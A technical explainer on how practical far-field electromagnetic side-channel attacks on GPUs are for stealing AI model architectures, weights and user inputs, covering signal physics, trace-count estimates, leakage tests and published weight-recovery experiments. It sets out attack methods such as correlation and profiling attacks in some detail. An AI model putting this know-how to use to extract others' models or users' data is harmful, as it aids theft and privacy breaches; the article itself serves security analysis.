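# How practical are far-field side-channel attacks on AI hardware?

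## What far-field leakage is and what it can reveal about an AI model

A side channel is a physical by-product of computation, such as radio emission or power draw, that carries information about the program or its data. Cryptographers have used side channels to extract secret keys from chips since the 1990s. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which emit radio signals that vary with the computation they perform. Most published attacks on these signals need a probe within millimetres of the hardware. In a far-field attack, the attacker instead places an antenna some distance away, perhaps in the next room, and tries to learn something secret about the model from the signals it picks up.

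Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how practical this is. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues describe ModelSpy, a system that recovers a neural network's layer structure from several metres away, and call it a "substantially more practical and stealthy attack". In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues measured signals from up to one metre away that depend on a language model's learned parameters, but judged exploiting them "not yet practical".

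Both can be right. The ModelSpy team means "more practical" than an attack that needs a sensor almost touching the GPU's power cable. More importantly, the two teams tried to recover different secrets, and one can be recovered from much farther away than the other. How the signal arises helps explain why.

### How a chip becomes a transmitter

A processor's transistors move a little charge each time they switch on or off. These changing currents produce changing electric and magnetic fields, and part of that energy leaves the circuit as radio waves. *Graphics Peeping Unit* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported that components that switch periodically, such as memory clocks and voltage regulators, produce strong signals that can travel several metres.

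A perfectly steady clock signal would tell an eavesdropper nothing except that the clock was running. It becomes useful when the chip's activity makes it stronger or weaker, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of its wave to transmit speech. Engineers call the steady signal a carrier. Horvath and colleagues model the leakage from their GPU this way:

s(t) = A(t) cos(2πft + φ)

Here t is time, f is the carrier's frequency, and φ is its phase, the point in its cycle where the wave starts. The attacker wants A(t), the changing strength. If A(t) rises and falls g times a second, the product contains energy at f, f + g and f − g, so the information sits in a narrow band around the carrier. A software-defined radio, a receiver that does much of its tuning in software, can shift that band down to low frequencies and keep only A(t). The attacker therefore doesn't need the very expensive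 equipment required to record the full signal at billions of samples a second.

Real carriers don't match the formula exactly. Manufacturers deliberately vary the frequency of many clocks, a technique called spread-spectrum clocking, so that emissions at any single frequency stay within the legal limits on interference. GPUs also change their clock speeds with the load. Neither kind of variation hides the signal, and Zhan and colleagues used the pattern of GPU speed changes to identify what the computer was doing.

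Some carriers are much stronger than others. Zhan and colleagues examined six graphics cards and could easily detect the memory clock, but could hardly detect the core clock, which times the arithmetic. Horvath and colleagues also found the memory signal much stronger, but they listened at the core clock's frequency because they expected the values of individual weights to affect the signal there. The signal ModelSpy uses mostly follows memory traffic, which rises and falls as the network moves from layer to layer.

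The signals from a layer and a single weight differ even more in duration than in strength. Xiao and colleagues report that one run of ResNet-101, an image-recognition network with about a hundred layers, takes about 0.1 seconds, so an average layer lasts around a millisecond. That is over two million times as long as one tick of a 2,565 MHz core clock, which lasts 0.39 nanoseconds. A single weight only slightly changes the energy of a few such ticks, which helps explain why layers are easier to detect.

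### What there is to steal

The easiest things to learn are whether a model is running, when, and how hard. Zhan and colleagues could tell from the memory clock whether a computer was launching Chrome, Firefox or LibreOffice Writer. In the recordings that Horvath and colleagues made of a language model, each generated token (a word or piece of a word) shows up as a separate block, so an attacker can count them. This information may interest a competitor, but it is probably more useful for preparing an attack, since it shows when to record. The set of memory-clock frequencies can also narrow down which GPU the target uses, and the attacker can then buy the same one to practise on.

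Architecture means the number, types and sizes of a network's layers. An attacker who knows it can build a stand-in for the victim's model and train it. Xiao and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to fool a self-driving car by putting stickers on a road sign. Stickers that deceive the stand-in are more likely to deceive the real model if the two share an architecture. The stand-in also helps an attacker copy the model's behaviour or find out whether a particular person's records were in its training data. Stealing weights by side channel also requires knowing the architecture, because the attacker has to know which multiplications the chip performs and in what order. But many companies adapt an open model whose architecture anyone can download, and in those cases the attacker gains little beyond learning which open model it is.

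When inputs and outputs leak, the victim is the user. People run language models on their own devices partly to keep medical or legal questions private. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, tested that privacy on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, running a language model with about a billion weights. They recovered words that the model generated and the general meaning of users' prompts, but their probe sat directly against the underside of the board. Working at a distance, Horvath and colleagues showed that the signal depends on the input, but they did not recover any input from it.

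Weights, the numbers a network learns in training, are the most valuable of these secrets and the hardest to get. Training can cost tens of millions of dollars and often uses data that nobody else has. Anyone with both the architecture and the weights can run or alter the model without its owner's consent. Thieves can also try to copy a model by sending it large numbers of queries. The owner can limit those queries or make the answers less precise, but has no such control over a radio signal.

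Large models have billions or even trillions of weights, which makes them hard to steal in full. Horvath and colleagues point out that many developers customise an open model with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small additional set. Only the additional weights are secret, so an attacker has far fewer to steal. They are also less valuable than a full set of secret weights, since the expensive part of the model was already public.

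### Where the far field begins

The fields around a source fade at different rates. Very close to the source, the strongest parts store energy nearby instead of carrying it away, and their amplitude is inversely proportional to the cube of distance. The amplitude of radiated radio waves is inversely proportional to distance itself, so doubling the distance cuts it to a half, while the energy-storing fields drop to an eighth. Engineers call the inner region the near field and the outer one the far field. Far-field results can be extrapolated to greater distances with some confidence, unlike near-field results.

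The usual formula for the boundary is

R = 2D²/λ

where D is the largest dimension of whatever is radiating and λ is the wavelength. It comes from geometry. Waves from the edge of the source travel slightly further to the antenna than waves from its centre, by about D²/8R. At the distance R = 2D²/λ this difference is a sixteenth of a wavelength, which engineers by convention treat as small enough to ignore.

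Horvath and colleagues apply the formula to their own experiment. At 2,565 MHz the wavelength is about 11.7 cm. They take the radiating source to be the GPU chip, 2.5 cm across, and get

R = 2 × (0.025 m)² / 0.117 m ≈ 0.01 m

or one centimetre. On that reckoning their antenna, first at 25 cm and then at 100 cm, was deep in the far field. They add a caution, though: the chip may not be the part that radiates. Current from the chip flows through the rest of the card, and any conductor of suitable length can act as an antenna. Suppose that the whole card radiates, and take 35 cm as a rough length for a large one. Then

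R = 2 × (0.35 m)² / 0.117 m ≈ 2.1 m

and both antenna positions fall inside the near field. The result is very sensitive to D because the formula squares it. Any radiating structure longer than about 24 cm puts an antenna at one metre on the near side of the line. At the 5 GHz that ModelSpy uses, where the wavelength is only 6 cm, a 35 cm source moves the boundary out to about 4 m.

The one-centimetre figure is also doubtful because the wavelength alone sets the boundary for a source much smaller than the wavelength. OSHA's *Electromagnetic Radiation* (1990), a technical memo from the US workplace-safety agency, gives two rules of thumb. The energy-storing zone, which is the innermost part of the near field, extends to λ/2π from the source, and the far field begins at about two wavelengths. At 2,565 MHz these distances are 1.9 cm and 23 cm. A point one centimetre from the chip is therefore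 in the energy-storing zone, whatever 2D²/λ gives. If the chip is the source, the antenna at 25 cm was barely in the far field and the one at 100 cm was well inside it.

The formula is also unreliable for the larger source. According to *A Study on Characterization of Near-Field Sub-Regions For Phased-Array Antennas* (2024), it is accurate for simple wire antennas only when D is at least five wavelengths, here 58 cm. *On Near-Far-Field Boundaries in Wireless Systems* (Stutz-Tirri, Dkhan and colleagues, 2026) compares six single-number boundaries with the fields that Maxwell's equations predict for several kinds of antenna, and finds that none of them is sufficient to locate the transition. It uses the standard engineering definition, under which the far field begins where the pattern of radiation in different directions stops changing with distance. An experimenter can check this by measuring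 at several distances and directions.

At one metre, the antenna was more than eight wavelengths from the card and well outside the zone of stored energy, so the signal Horvath and colleagues detected there was still almost certainly a travelling wave. But if the whole card radiates, the signal need not fade at the far-field rate between 25 cm and 100 cm, so measurements at those two distances are not a sound basis for predicting what an antenna would pick up at five metres.

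### From a recording to a secret

A trace is a recording of the signal during one run of the computation. Each trace is mostly noise, so attackers collect many and look for patterns across them.

The easiest thing to establish is that a pattern exists. In the usual leakage-detection test, known as TVLA, the experimenter records one set of traces with some value held fixed, say a particular weight, and another set with that value chosen at random each time. At every moment in the trace the test compares the two averages:

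t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂)

where m is the average of each set, v its variance and n the number of traces. By convention, a t above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as leakage. Two properties of the test are easy to overlook. The denominator shrinks as the number of traces grows, so even a minute difference will cross the line eventually. And a long trace gives chance many opportunities. The recordings that Alhalawani and colleagues tested have about 11 million samples each, and if these were independent, pure noise would push some 76 of them past 4.5. In their case it hardly matters, since they went on to recover actual words, but a bare threshold crossing in a long trace is weak evidence.

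A correlation attack (CPA) goes further and tries to find the value. The attacker guesses the secret, works out what signal each guess implies, and sees which prediction fits best. Take an invented chip that multiplies a known input by a secret weight, and suppose that its signal grows with the number of 1s in the binary form of the result. The attacker knows that the weight is 3, 5 or 9 and records four runs:

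| Known input | Measured signal | Prediction if weight is 3 | Prediction if weight is 5 | Prediction if weight is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Correlation with measurement | | 0.99 | −0.08 | 0.27 |

The guess of 3 is the best match by a wide margin. If the weight is 3, the attack has put the correct value at rank 0, the top of the list. If the weight is 9, the correct value is at rank 1, and the attacker would pick the wrong value. Real attacks work the same way, but with thousands of candidates and far more noise.

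In a profiling attack, the attacker doesn't need a theory of how the signal relates to the data. They buy a similar device, record its signal while it processes known data, and train a program to recognise the data from the recordings. Alhalawani and colleagues recorded 2,415 traces for each of 50 sensitive words, and their classifier picked the right word 97.2% of the time. A second version of their attack could handle words outside the training set, but not precisely enough to read the text. In half the cases, the correct token was among the top 54 candidates out of the 128,256 tokens the model can produce, which is far better than guessing.

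Experiments that go from observing leakage to exploiting it usually rely on a good deal of help from the experimenter. Alhalawani and colleagues fixed the processor's speed and had the board signal when the relevant computation began, then used that signal to cut their traces to length. They acknowledge that a real attacker would not have that signal. In the far-field weight test, Horvath and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights and needed only the eighth. Uncertainty about each weight also multiplies quickly. If the correct value is somewhere in the top twelve for each of eight weights, about 430 million combinations remain, and the attacker needs some way to recognise the right one.

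An end-to-end attack recovers something usable from an unmodified machine in its normal surroundings, without the operator's cooperation. ModelSpy comes closer to this than the weight experiment, since it reconstructs previously unseen architectures and needs no access to the target's software while capturing the signal. But both 2026 teams ran the target machines themselves.

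## How distance and noise set the number of traces

Moving an antenna away from a chip weakens the signal, but an attacker can often make up for this by recording more traces. Each trace requires another run of the model, so recording more takes longer. At ten runs a second, about the speed Xiao and colleagues report for ResNet-101, a thousand traces take under two minutes and a billion take more than three years.

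### Signal-to-noise ratio and correlation

Take one moment in the computation, say the multiplication of a known input by a secret weight, and call the attacker's measurement of that moment L. It has two parts:

L = S + E

S is the part that depends on the secret. E is everything else, including hiss in the receiver, other radio signals and the chip's unrelated work. The signal-to-noise ratio is

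SNR = Var(S) / Var(E)

where Var, the variance, is the average squared distance from the mean. Mangard (2004), in *Hardware Countermeasures against DPA*, introduced this ratio to side-channel research. The aim was to let chip designers calculate how many more measurements a countermeasure would force on an attacker before they paid to build the chip. (DPA, differential power analysis, is the family of statistical attacks to which the correlation attack belongs.)

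Mangard's definition of SNR is stricter than the one radio engineers use, because it counts only the variation that the secret causes as signal. A clock signal can be much stronger than the noise at several metres while Mangard's SNR is close to zero.

An attacker who guesses the weight correctly, and knows how the chip leaks, can predict S. The correlation between the prediction and the measurement is then

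ρ = Cov(S, L) / √(Var(S) × Var(L))

Since S and E are independent, the covariance on top is just Var(S), and Var(L) is Var(S) + Var(E). Dividing through gives

ρ = √(SNR / (1 + SNR))

When the SNR is far below 1, as it usually is at a distance, the correlation ρ is almost exactly √SNR. An SNR of 0.0001 gives a correlation of 0.01. Real attackers get a lower correlation because their predictions don't match S perfectly. If a prediction's correlation with S is 0.5, ρ halves.

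### From correlation to a number of traces

Wrong guesses also produce some correlation by chance, typically of about 1/√N after N traces. The attacker needs enough traces for the correct guess to stand out from them. The textbook *Power Analysis Attacks* (Mangard, Oswald and Popp, 2007) sets out the standard estimate:

N ≈ 3 + 8 (z / ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)))²

The logarithm comes from a transformation introduced by the statistician Ronald Fisher. If r is a correlation measured from N traces, then ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) follows a bell curve with variance close to 1/(N − 3). The difference between the correct guess's value and a wrong guess's value therefore has variance of about 2/(N − 3). The formula comes from setting the expected difference equal to z standard deviations. With z = 3.72, the correct guess has a 99.99% chance of scoring higher than any particular wrong one.

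For small ρ the logarithm is about 2ρ, and the estimate shrinks to a rule of thumb:

N ≈ 28/ρ² ≈ 28/SNR

| Correlation ρ | SNR | Traces needed | Time at ten runs a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2,800 | 5 minutes |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 280,000 | 8 hours |
| 0.003 | 0.000009 | 3.1 million | 3.6 days |

At a correlation of 0.99, as in the invented four-run example earlier, the formula asks for only seven traces.

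These figures are optimistic in two ways. First, they compare the correct value with only one wrong value, but a 16-bit weight has 65,535 wrong values. If each has a 0.01% chance of scoring higher than the correct value, we would expect six or seven to do so. Reducing the chance that any of them does to about 1% requires raising z to about 5.1, which modestly increases the number of traces from 28/ρ² to roughly 52/ρ².

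Similar candidates are a more serious problem. The formula assumes that a wrong guess predicts nothing, but two weights close in value often produce similar predictions. If two candidates' predictions have a correlation of 0.9, telling them apart takes about ten times as many traces as the formula gives.

A recording of a full run covers every weight the chip used in that run, so an attacker can use the same traces to recover all of them. More weights therefore require more computing to analyse the traces, but not necessarily more traces.

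### Averaging repeated runs

Many teams average their traces before analysing them. If the target repeats exactly the same computation n times, averaging the n traces leaves S unchanged and reduces the variance of independent noise to Var(E)/n. The SNR rises n-fold, so the attacker needs only N/n averaged traces. This saves storage and computing time, but each averaged trace takes n runs, so the attacker still needs the target to run N times.

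Averaging also makes trace counts easy to misread. In *Multi-Screaming-Channel Attacks*, Guillaume, Pelcat and colleagues (2025) attacked encryption on a Bluetooth chip whose radio transmitter accidentally broadcasts signs of the chip's computation. In one set of experiments, each attack used 750 traces, each the average of ten recordings, so it used 7,500 recordings in total. Averaging ten recordings cuts the noise variance, which the SNR uses, by a factor of ten. The paper describes averaging as dividing the noise "energy" by the square root of the number of recordings, but that is the reduction in the noise's amplitude.

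Averaging runs that use the same input can increase the total number of runs needed. Suppose a chip multiplies thousands of weights at once and the attacker wants one of them. The other multiplications act as noise, but if the input never changes, this noise is the same in every run and averaging doesn't reduce it. If the attacker changes the input on every run, this noise varies too, and the correlation calculation averages it out along with the other noise.

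With several receivers, an attacker can also record one run on several frequencies. Combining two frequencies that carry the same leakage with independent noise doubles the SNR. Guillaume and colleagues found that combining frequencies halved the number of traces they needed, although the gain levels off as an attacker adds more frequencies. Values that made the signal stronger at 2.464 GHz made it weaker at 2.592 GHz, so the team had to invert one of the two signals before averaging them to avoid cancelling part of the leakage.

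### How the count grows with distance

Far-field amplitude falls as 1/d, where d is the distance, and variance is proportional to the square of amplitude, so Var(S) falls as 1/d². If nearly all the noise comes from the receiver, Var(E) stays the same at any distance. The SNR then falls as 1/d², and N grows as d². An attack that takes 1,000 traces at one metre would take 25,000 at five metres and 100,000 at ten.

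Much closer to the chip, where amplitude falls as 1/d³, N grows as d⁶. Quadrupling the distance there requires 4,096 times as many traces, compared with 16 times in the far field. A trace count measured a few millimetres from the chip is therefore a poor guide to the count at a metre.

Zajic, Prvulovic and Chu (2017), in *Path Loss Prediction for Electromagnetic Side-Channel Signals*, measured how such signals fade with distance. Their source was a small FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, set up as a simple processor. It ran a loop that alternated at a steady rate between two instructions, such as loading data from cache and loading it from main memory. The alternation made the clock signal stronger and weaker, which put energy into two sidebands, one on each side of the clock frequency.

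A horn antenna picked up two harmonics (multiples) of the processor clock, at about 1 GHz and 2.6 GHz, at distances of up to three metres. The received power of both the carriers and the sidebands closely matched 1/d², where d is the distance, as the theory predicts. The sidebands had between a hundredth and a thousandth of the carrier's power (20 to 30 dB less), but they were still 20 to 30 dB above the noise of the measuring equipment.

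The team also measured the signal that the loop produced directly at 215 kHz, where the wavelength is 1.4 km and an antenna anywhere in the building is in the near field. The magnetic field fell more slowly with distance d than the 1/d³ they expected, and a mixture of 1/d² and 1/d³ fitted well. They could receive this signal from several metres away too.

These measurements are good evidence for the d² rule, but not for any particular range. Nobody knows in advance how much power a circuit leaks or how well its wiring works as an antenna, so the team had to calibrate their model with a measurement at 25 cm. Predicting the range of a GPU's signal would require a similar measurement of that GPU. The signal was also unusually easy to detect because it came from the difference between two kinds of instruction, repeated continuously. The value of a weight only slightly changes the signal from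 one kind of instruction.

Receiver noise also increases with bandwidth. For the low-frequency measurements, the loop repeated steadily enough for the team to set their analyser to a bandwidth of 1 Hz, which shuts out nearly all the noise. A receiver that has to follow brief events needs a much wider band. A bandwidth of 1 MHz lets in a million times as much receiver noise as 1 Hz, or 60 dB more.

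### When the square law fails

Zajic and colleagues left the rest of their FPGA idle. A working GPU runs thousands of calculations at once, and the noise they make travels to the antenna along with the signal and fades at the same rate. Let C be the variance of this chip noise and R that of the receiver noise, both measured at one metre as multiples of the signal's variance there. The estimate becomes

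N ≈ 28 (C + Rd²)

If C = 1,000 and R = 10, the attack needs about 28,000 traces at one metre and only twice as many, 56,000, at ten. Extrapolating from the one-metre result with the square law would give 2.8 million traces at ten metres, overstating the target's safety by a factor of fifty. Beyond ten metres, receiver noise dominates and the count approaches the square law, reaching 280,000 at thirty metres. A useful prediction of range needs measurements at two or more distances, because a measurement at one distance can't separate C from R.

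Obstacles and reflections affect the number of traces less predictably than distance does. A wall that blocks 90% of the power multiplies the number by ten if receiver noise dominates. Waves that bounce off walls and furniture can strengthen or cancel the direct wave, and moving the antenna a few centimetres can change the effect. Guillaume and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an obstacle stood between the target and an attacker 55 cm away. Combining the signals from two antennas 3 cm apart solved the problem. Other transmitters also interfere, and their signals don't fade as the attacker moves away from the target. Wi-Fi can swamp some of the frequencies that would otherwise be the most useful.

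A better antenna can make up for a lot of distance. The horn that Zajic and colleagues used has a gain of 9 dBi, so it collects about eight times as much power from the direction it faces as an antenna that receives equally from all directions. For attacks at 15 and 30 metres, Guillaume and colleagues used an antenna with a gain of 26 dBi, which collects about 400 times as much. That is 50 times the power the horn collects, so where receiver noise dominates, an attacker using it can stand seven times as far away without needing more traces. The higher gain doesn't help against noise from the chip itself or from a machine beside it, since the antenna collects more of that too.

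Timing errors, by contrast, increase the number of traces needed, because a correlation attack compares the same moment across many traces and works less well if that moment shifts between them. If the moment falls where the attacker expects in only a tenth of the traces, and the rest contribute only noise, the correlation drops to a tenth and the attacker needs a hundred times as many traces. Laboratories usually avoid this with a timing signal from the target, as Alhalawani and colleagues did. Without one, the attacker has to align the traces by finding recognisable patterns in them, which becomes harder as the noise grows. The number of traces can then increase faster than d², because moving further away both weakens the signal and makes the traces harder to align.

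### Why detecting a leak is easier than using it

Suppose that a t-test compares two sets of N/2 traces whose true averages differ by δ, and that the noise has standard deviation σ. The expected value of t is then δ√N/(2σ). Setting this to the usual threshold of 4.5 gives

N ≈ 81 (σ/δ)²

With 300,000 traces, the test has a 50% chance of detecting a difference δ of just 1.6% of the noise σ. By the general formula in Whitnall and Oswald (2019), *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, a 95% chance requires about 151(σ/δ)² traces, or some 560,000 for the same difference.

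A positive detection result doesn't reveal the value of any weight, but the formulas aren't the main reason for the gap between detection and recovery. If a single bit shifts the signal by δ and the attacker correlates against that bit, then ρ is δ/(2σ). The number of traces for recovery, 28/ρ², becomes 112(σ/δ)², which isn't much more than the 81(σ/δ)² for detection.

The larger difference is in what the experimenter controls. To compare a fixed weight with random ones, someone has to load those weights onto the chip, which an attacker who is trying to learn them can't do. The experimenter can also choose a fixed value that produces a large difference. Whitnall and Oswald note that fixed-versus-random differences involve more than one bit and can be several times larger than the effect of one. If the difference is five times as large, δ for a single bit is a fifth of what the test measured,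 and correlating against that bit takes about 35 times as many traces as the test did. (The fixed value can also be an unlucky choice. If it produces a signal close to the average of the random ones, the test may miss a leak that an attacker could use.)

The test also counts any difference, whatever its timing or cause. An attacker has to know what caused the difference and then distinguish the correct value from every alternative, one weight at a time.

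Whitnall and Oswald argue that an attack should generally need fewer traces than detection, because the attacker targets one known weakness with a method designed for it, while an evaluator must search for many possible weaknesses at many points in the trace. They warn against using the number of traces needed for detection to measure how well a device resists attack. So a far-field t-test result above 4.5 doesn't show that theft is possible, and the number of traces behind it doesn't show how hard theft would be.

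### Criticism of the t-test

Statisticians and cryptographers have studied the t-test closely because regulators and industry wanted a simple pass-or-fail check. *Does My Device Leak Information?* (Mather, Oswald and colleagues, 2013) examined how many traces such tests need to find leaks of a given size. In 2016 the international standard ISO 17825 made the t-test the only required check against differential attacks on symmetric encryption, in which both parties share one key.

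Whitnall and Oswald found that the standard was likely to fail devices that are secure. It allows a 5% risk of a false alarm at every point in the trace, however many points there are. It requires a second experiment to confirm any leak, but once a trace has 600 points, the chance of two false alarms at the same point and in the same direction is still more than half. With the stricter threshold of 4.5 and a second experiment, that chance is less than 0.1% even for a trace of 11 million points, the length that Alhalawani and colleagues recorded. Far-field studies can therefore make a t-test much more convincing by repeating it on new traces.

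The opposite error, missing a real leak, is harder to rule out. To find how large a leak must be to be usable, Whitnall and Oswald attacked AES, a widely used cipher, on three small chips. The smallest differences that reliably gave away part of the key were between 4% and 6% of the noise. They also cite other researchers' successful attacks on protected hardware, which used up to 500 million traces, as evidence that differences of about 0.1% can matter. The less demanding of the testing standard's two levels uses 10,000 traces, and they calculate that a single test at that level would miss a difference of 0.1% about 97% of the time.

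Finding no leakage at five metres is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the experimenters also report the smallest difference they could have detected. With 300,000 traces, they can detect a difference of 1.6%. This is smaller than any difference Whitnall and Oswald exploited on their three chips but much larger than 0.1%, so its size alone isn't enough to determine whether an attacker could use it.

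Standaert (2017), in *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, recommends using such tests more narrowly, to help establish a device's "security order", which describes how complicated a statistic an attacker has to compute to find any sign of the secret. The average is enough on an unprotected chip, but on a well-protected one the average is the same whatever the secret is, so the attacker has to look at the variance or at combinations of several moments, which usually takes far more traces.

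### Where more traces stop helping

By the argument so far, an attacker can overcome any weakness in the signal by collecting enough traces. Information theory sets a minimum on how many that takes. In *One for all*, Mangard, Oswald and Standaert (2011) compared two measures of how exposed a device is, the number of traces a correlation attack needs and the mutual information, which is how many bits a trace reveals about the secret. In the practical setting they defined, the two measures were equally suitable for comparing devices.

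If the noise follows a bell curve, one measurement can reveal at most

½ log₂(1 + SNR)

bits. At an SNR of 0.0001 that is about 0.00007 bits, so recovering an unknown 16-bit weight takes at least 220,000 measurements, however good the analysis. A correlation attack on all 65,536 candidates needs about 520,000. A neural network could do better by finding more moments in each trace that depend on the weight, but it can't extract more from a single moment than the limit allows.

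Sometimes the signal contains no information that could separate two candidates. If 6 had been among the candidates for the invented chip's weight, it would have tied with 3, because that chip's signal depends only on the number of 1s in the result, and doubling a binary number adds a zero at the end. 12 and 24 would also have tied with 3. The predictions for these weights are identical for every input, so even a million traces would not break the tie.

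Parallel hardware creates another kind of tie. Suppose two multipliers receive the same input at the same time, one holding the weight 3 and the other 9, and the antenna picks up only their combined signal. Swapping the weights would not change that signal for any input. The attacker might learn that the weights are 3 and 9, but would need another signal to learn which multiplier holds which weight, perhaps from a later step that treats the two results differently.

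The choice of carrier can impose the same limit on a whole model. If a GPU moves the same amount of data whatever the weights are, and the weights don't affect the memory signal in any other way, then an attacker who recorded that signal for a year would learn about the layers very precisely but learn nothing about the weights.

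## Weight recovery with a probe on the chip

A probe on or right beside the chip picks up the clearest signal, so results from such probes are roughly the best a distant attacker could hope for. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023; presented at USENIX Security 2025) was the first work to recover a neural network's weights from a GPU this way. It targeted the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, small Nvidia boards made for devices such as cameras and drones.

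The attack works because a GPU can't compute a layer's output in one step. A convolutional layer, the main type in image-recognition networks, slides a small grid of weights called a kernel across the image. At each position the chip multiplies each weight by the input beneath it and keeps a running total:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

where sⱼ is the total after j weights. An attacker who knows the inputs and the earlier weights only has to guess wⱼ. When the chip overwrites the old total with the new one, the energy it uses depends on how many bits flip. Changing 0101 to 0110, for example, flips two. The number of flips therefore serves as the prediction in a correlation attack on wⱼ. Guessing all nine 16-bit weights of a 3 × 3 kernel together would mean trying 2¹⁴⁴ combinations. Taking them in turn means nine searches of about 35,000 candidates each, since the team considered only values between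 −5 and 5.

The researchers attacked a version of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network with millions of weights, using random rather than trained weights. On the Jetson Nano, which used 16-bit floating-point weights, they reported extracting 9,564 parameters from the first two layers with up to 20 million traces. On the Orin Nano, which used 8-bit integer weights, they extracted 316 from the first layer. These took 300,000 traces on average and 3 million at most. Recording the traces from the Jetson Nano took ten days, and the analysis then took six minutes per weight. At that rate, analyzing a million weights would take one machine more than eleven years, although many machines could share the work.

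BarraCUDA went much further than earlier attacks. *SoK*, a survey by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), lists 27 physical attacks on neural networks. Six targeted GPUs, and of those only BarraCUDA recovered weights. The other weight-recovery attacks targeted simpler chips, many running at 100 MHz or less, compared with 625 and 920 MHz for the two Jetsons. Most of those attacks were demonstrated on a single 3 × 3 kernel.

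### Why parallel chips are harder to read

A simple microcontroller does one multiplication at a time. A GPU runs many threads (separate strands of a program) at once, in groups of 32 that Nvidia calls warps, and a probe picks up all of them together. Suppose that n threads contribute equally and independently to the signal, each with variance V, and that all other noise has variance R. If the attacker predicts only one thread, the rest act as noise, and the correlation ρ is given by

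ρ² = V / (nV + R)

BarraCUDA modelled one thread. But if all n threads use the same weight with different known inputs, the attacker can predict every thread and add the predictions up. Then

ρ² = nV / (nV + R)

which is n times as large, so the attack needs about a factor of n fewer traces.

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues used this idea against Tensor Cores, the parts of newer Nvidia GPUs that multiply small matrices and that language models rely on heavily. One instruction in their test combined 16 sets of inputs with the weights of eight kernels, giving 128 results. Each weight affects only 16 of them. The team added up the predicted bit flips for these 16 and treated the other 112 as noise. By the formula above, this could reduce the number of traces needed by a factor of up to 16 compared with predicting a single result.

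Their second improvement relies on the chip using each weight at many moments in one trace, as the kernel passes over the whole image. The team added the signal at two or three of these moments, squared the sum because that worked best in their experiments, and correlated the result with the sum of the predictions. Cryptographers developed such combinations to defeat masking, a defence that splits a secret into random parts, but the team used them to get more information from each trace.

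More threads don't always add much noise. BarraCUDA reports that when the Orin Nano processed 16 images together instead of one, the number of threads rose from 512 to 7,232, but the number of traces needed rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000. The chip can run only a limited number of threads at once, so most of the extra ones had to wait.

### How many traces Kraken needed

Kraken recovered all 288 first-layer weights of a two-layer network running on an Orin Nano at 920 MHz. Each layer had 32 kernels of nine 8-bit weights. Some parts of the GPU did not leak every weight, so a probe in one place might not have been enough.

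Their paper says that modelling a whole warp takes 300,000 traces on average, but in the next sentence it says that 100,000 are enough on average. It doesn't explain the difference or list the count for each weight, and the plots given as evidence show individual weights. The safest reading is that a typical weight took between 100,000 and 300,000 traces.

The paper contrasts this with the "millions of traces" that BarraCUDA needed. BarraCUDA did need millions for 16-bit weights and the hardest 8-bit ones, but it also averaged 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same type of board. On a like-for-like comparison, Kraken therefore needed between a third as many traces and the same number. Even the same number would be progress, because Kraken's target ran at a higher clock speed and did more of its work in parallel.

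The lowest figure, about 10,000 traces, comes from one weight in the first kernel, with three moments combined. Combining three equally informative moments with independent noise would cut the number of traces needed about threefold, so it can't by itself explain a tenfold drop from 100,000. The team also recorded the examples with two and three moments from different parts of the GPU, and they say finding the best spot for the probe matters more than combining moments. The 10,000 figure is a best case and a poor estimate for a whole layer.

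Even a requirement of 100,000 traces implies a weak signal. By the rule of thumb N ≈ 28/ρ², where N is the number of traces needed and ρ is the correlation, ρ was only about 0.017 with the probe right at the chip.

### From one layer to a whole model

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) found in simulation that deeper layers need more traces, contrary to what the BarraCUDA team had expected. The two papers share three authors.

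To estimate the noise in its measurements, BarraCUDA simulated the attack with 12.24 million traces and adjusted the noise until the results were consistent with the real attack's. The simulated attack got 86% of the first layer's weights exactly right and 76% of the second's, which implies that the real attack missed some too. The matching noise had a standard deviation of 850 bit flips. If each of 16 bits flips half the time, the signal's variance is 4, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is about 0.0000055. The earlier estimate for a 16-bit weight, 52/SNR, then gives 9.4 million traces, close to the 12.24 million that BarraCUDA used.

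BarraCUDA also made the task easier than a real theft would be. Besides using random weights, it gave the attack the true values of all earlier weights at every step. Qaiss and colleagues repeated the simulation with a trained network and ordinary images, and made the attack rely on its own earlier estimates. The attack then recovered only 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly, and 1.7% of the second layer's.

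Depth makes the attack harder partly because a correlation attack needs varied inputs. A trained network discards detail from layer to layer, so its deeper layers receive less varied inputs than its first. Rounding also hides differences between candidate weights. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.008 apart. If the running total is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so two weights that give those products produce the same signal for that input. In a simulated attack on an eight-layer network, 150,000 noise-free traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly. The same kind of simulated attack on the AES cipher needs fewer than ten traces.

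A thief may not need an exact copy, though. With 5,000 noise-free traces, Qaiss and colleagues built a copy of the eight-layer network that classified images as accurately as the original. An 11-layer network took 20,000 traces. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 traces were not enough, and the computing for that one attempt cost over $5,000. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 8 bit flips, about a hundredth of the level they estimated for BarraCUDA, raised the number of traces needed for the eight-layer network from 5,000 to about 400,000.

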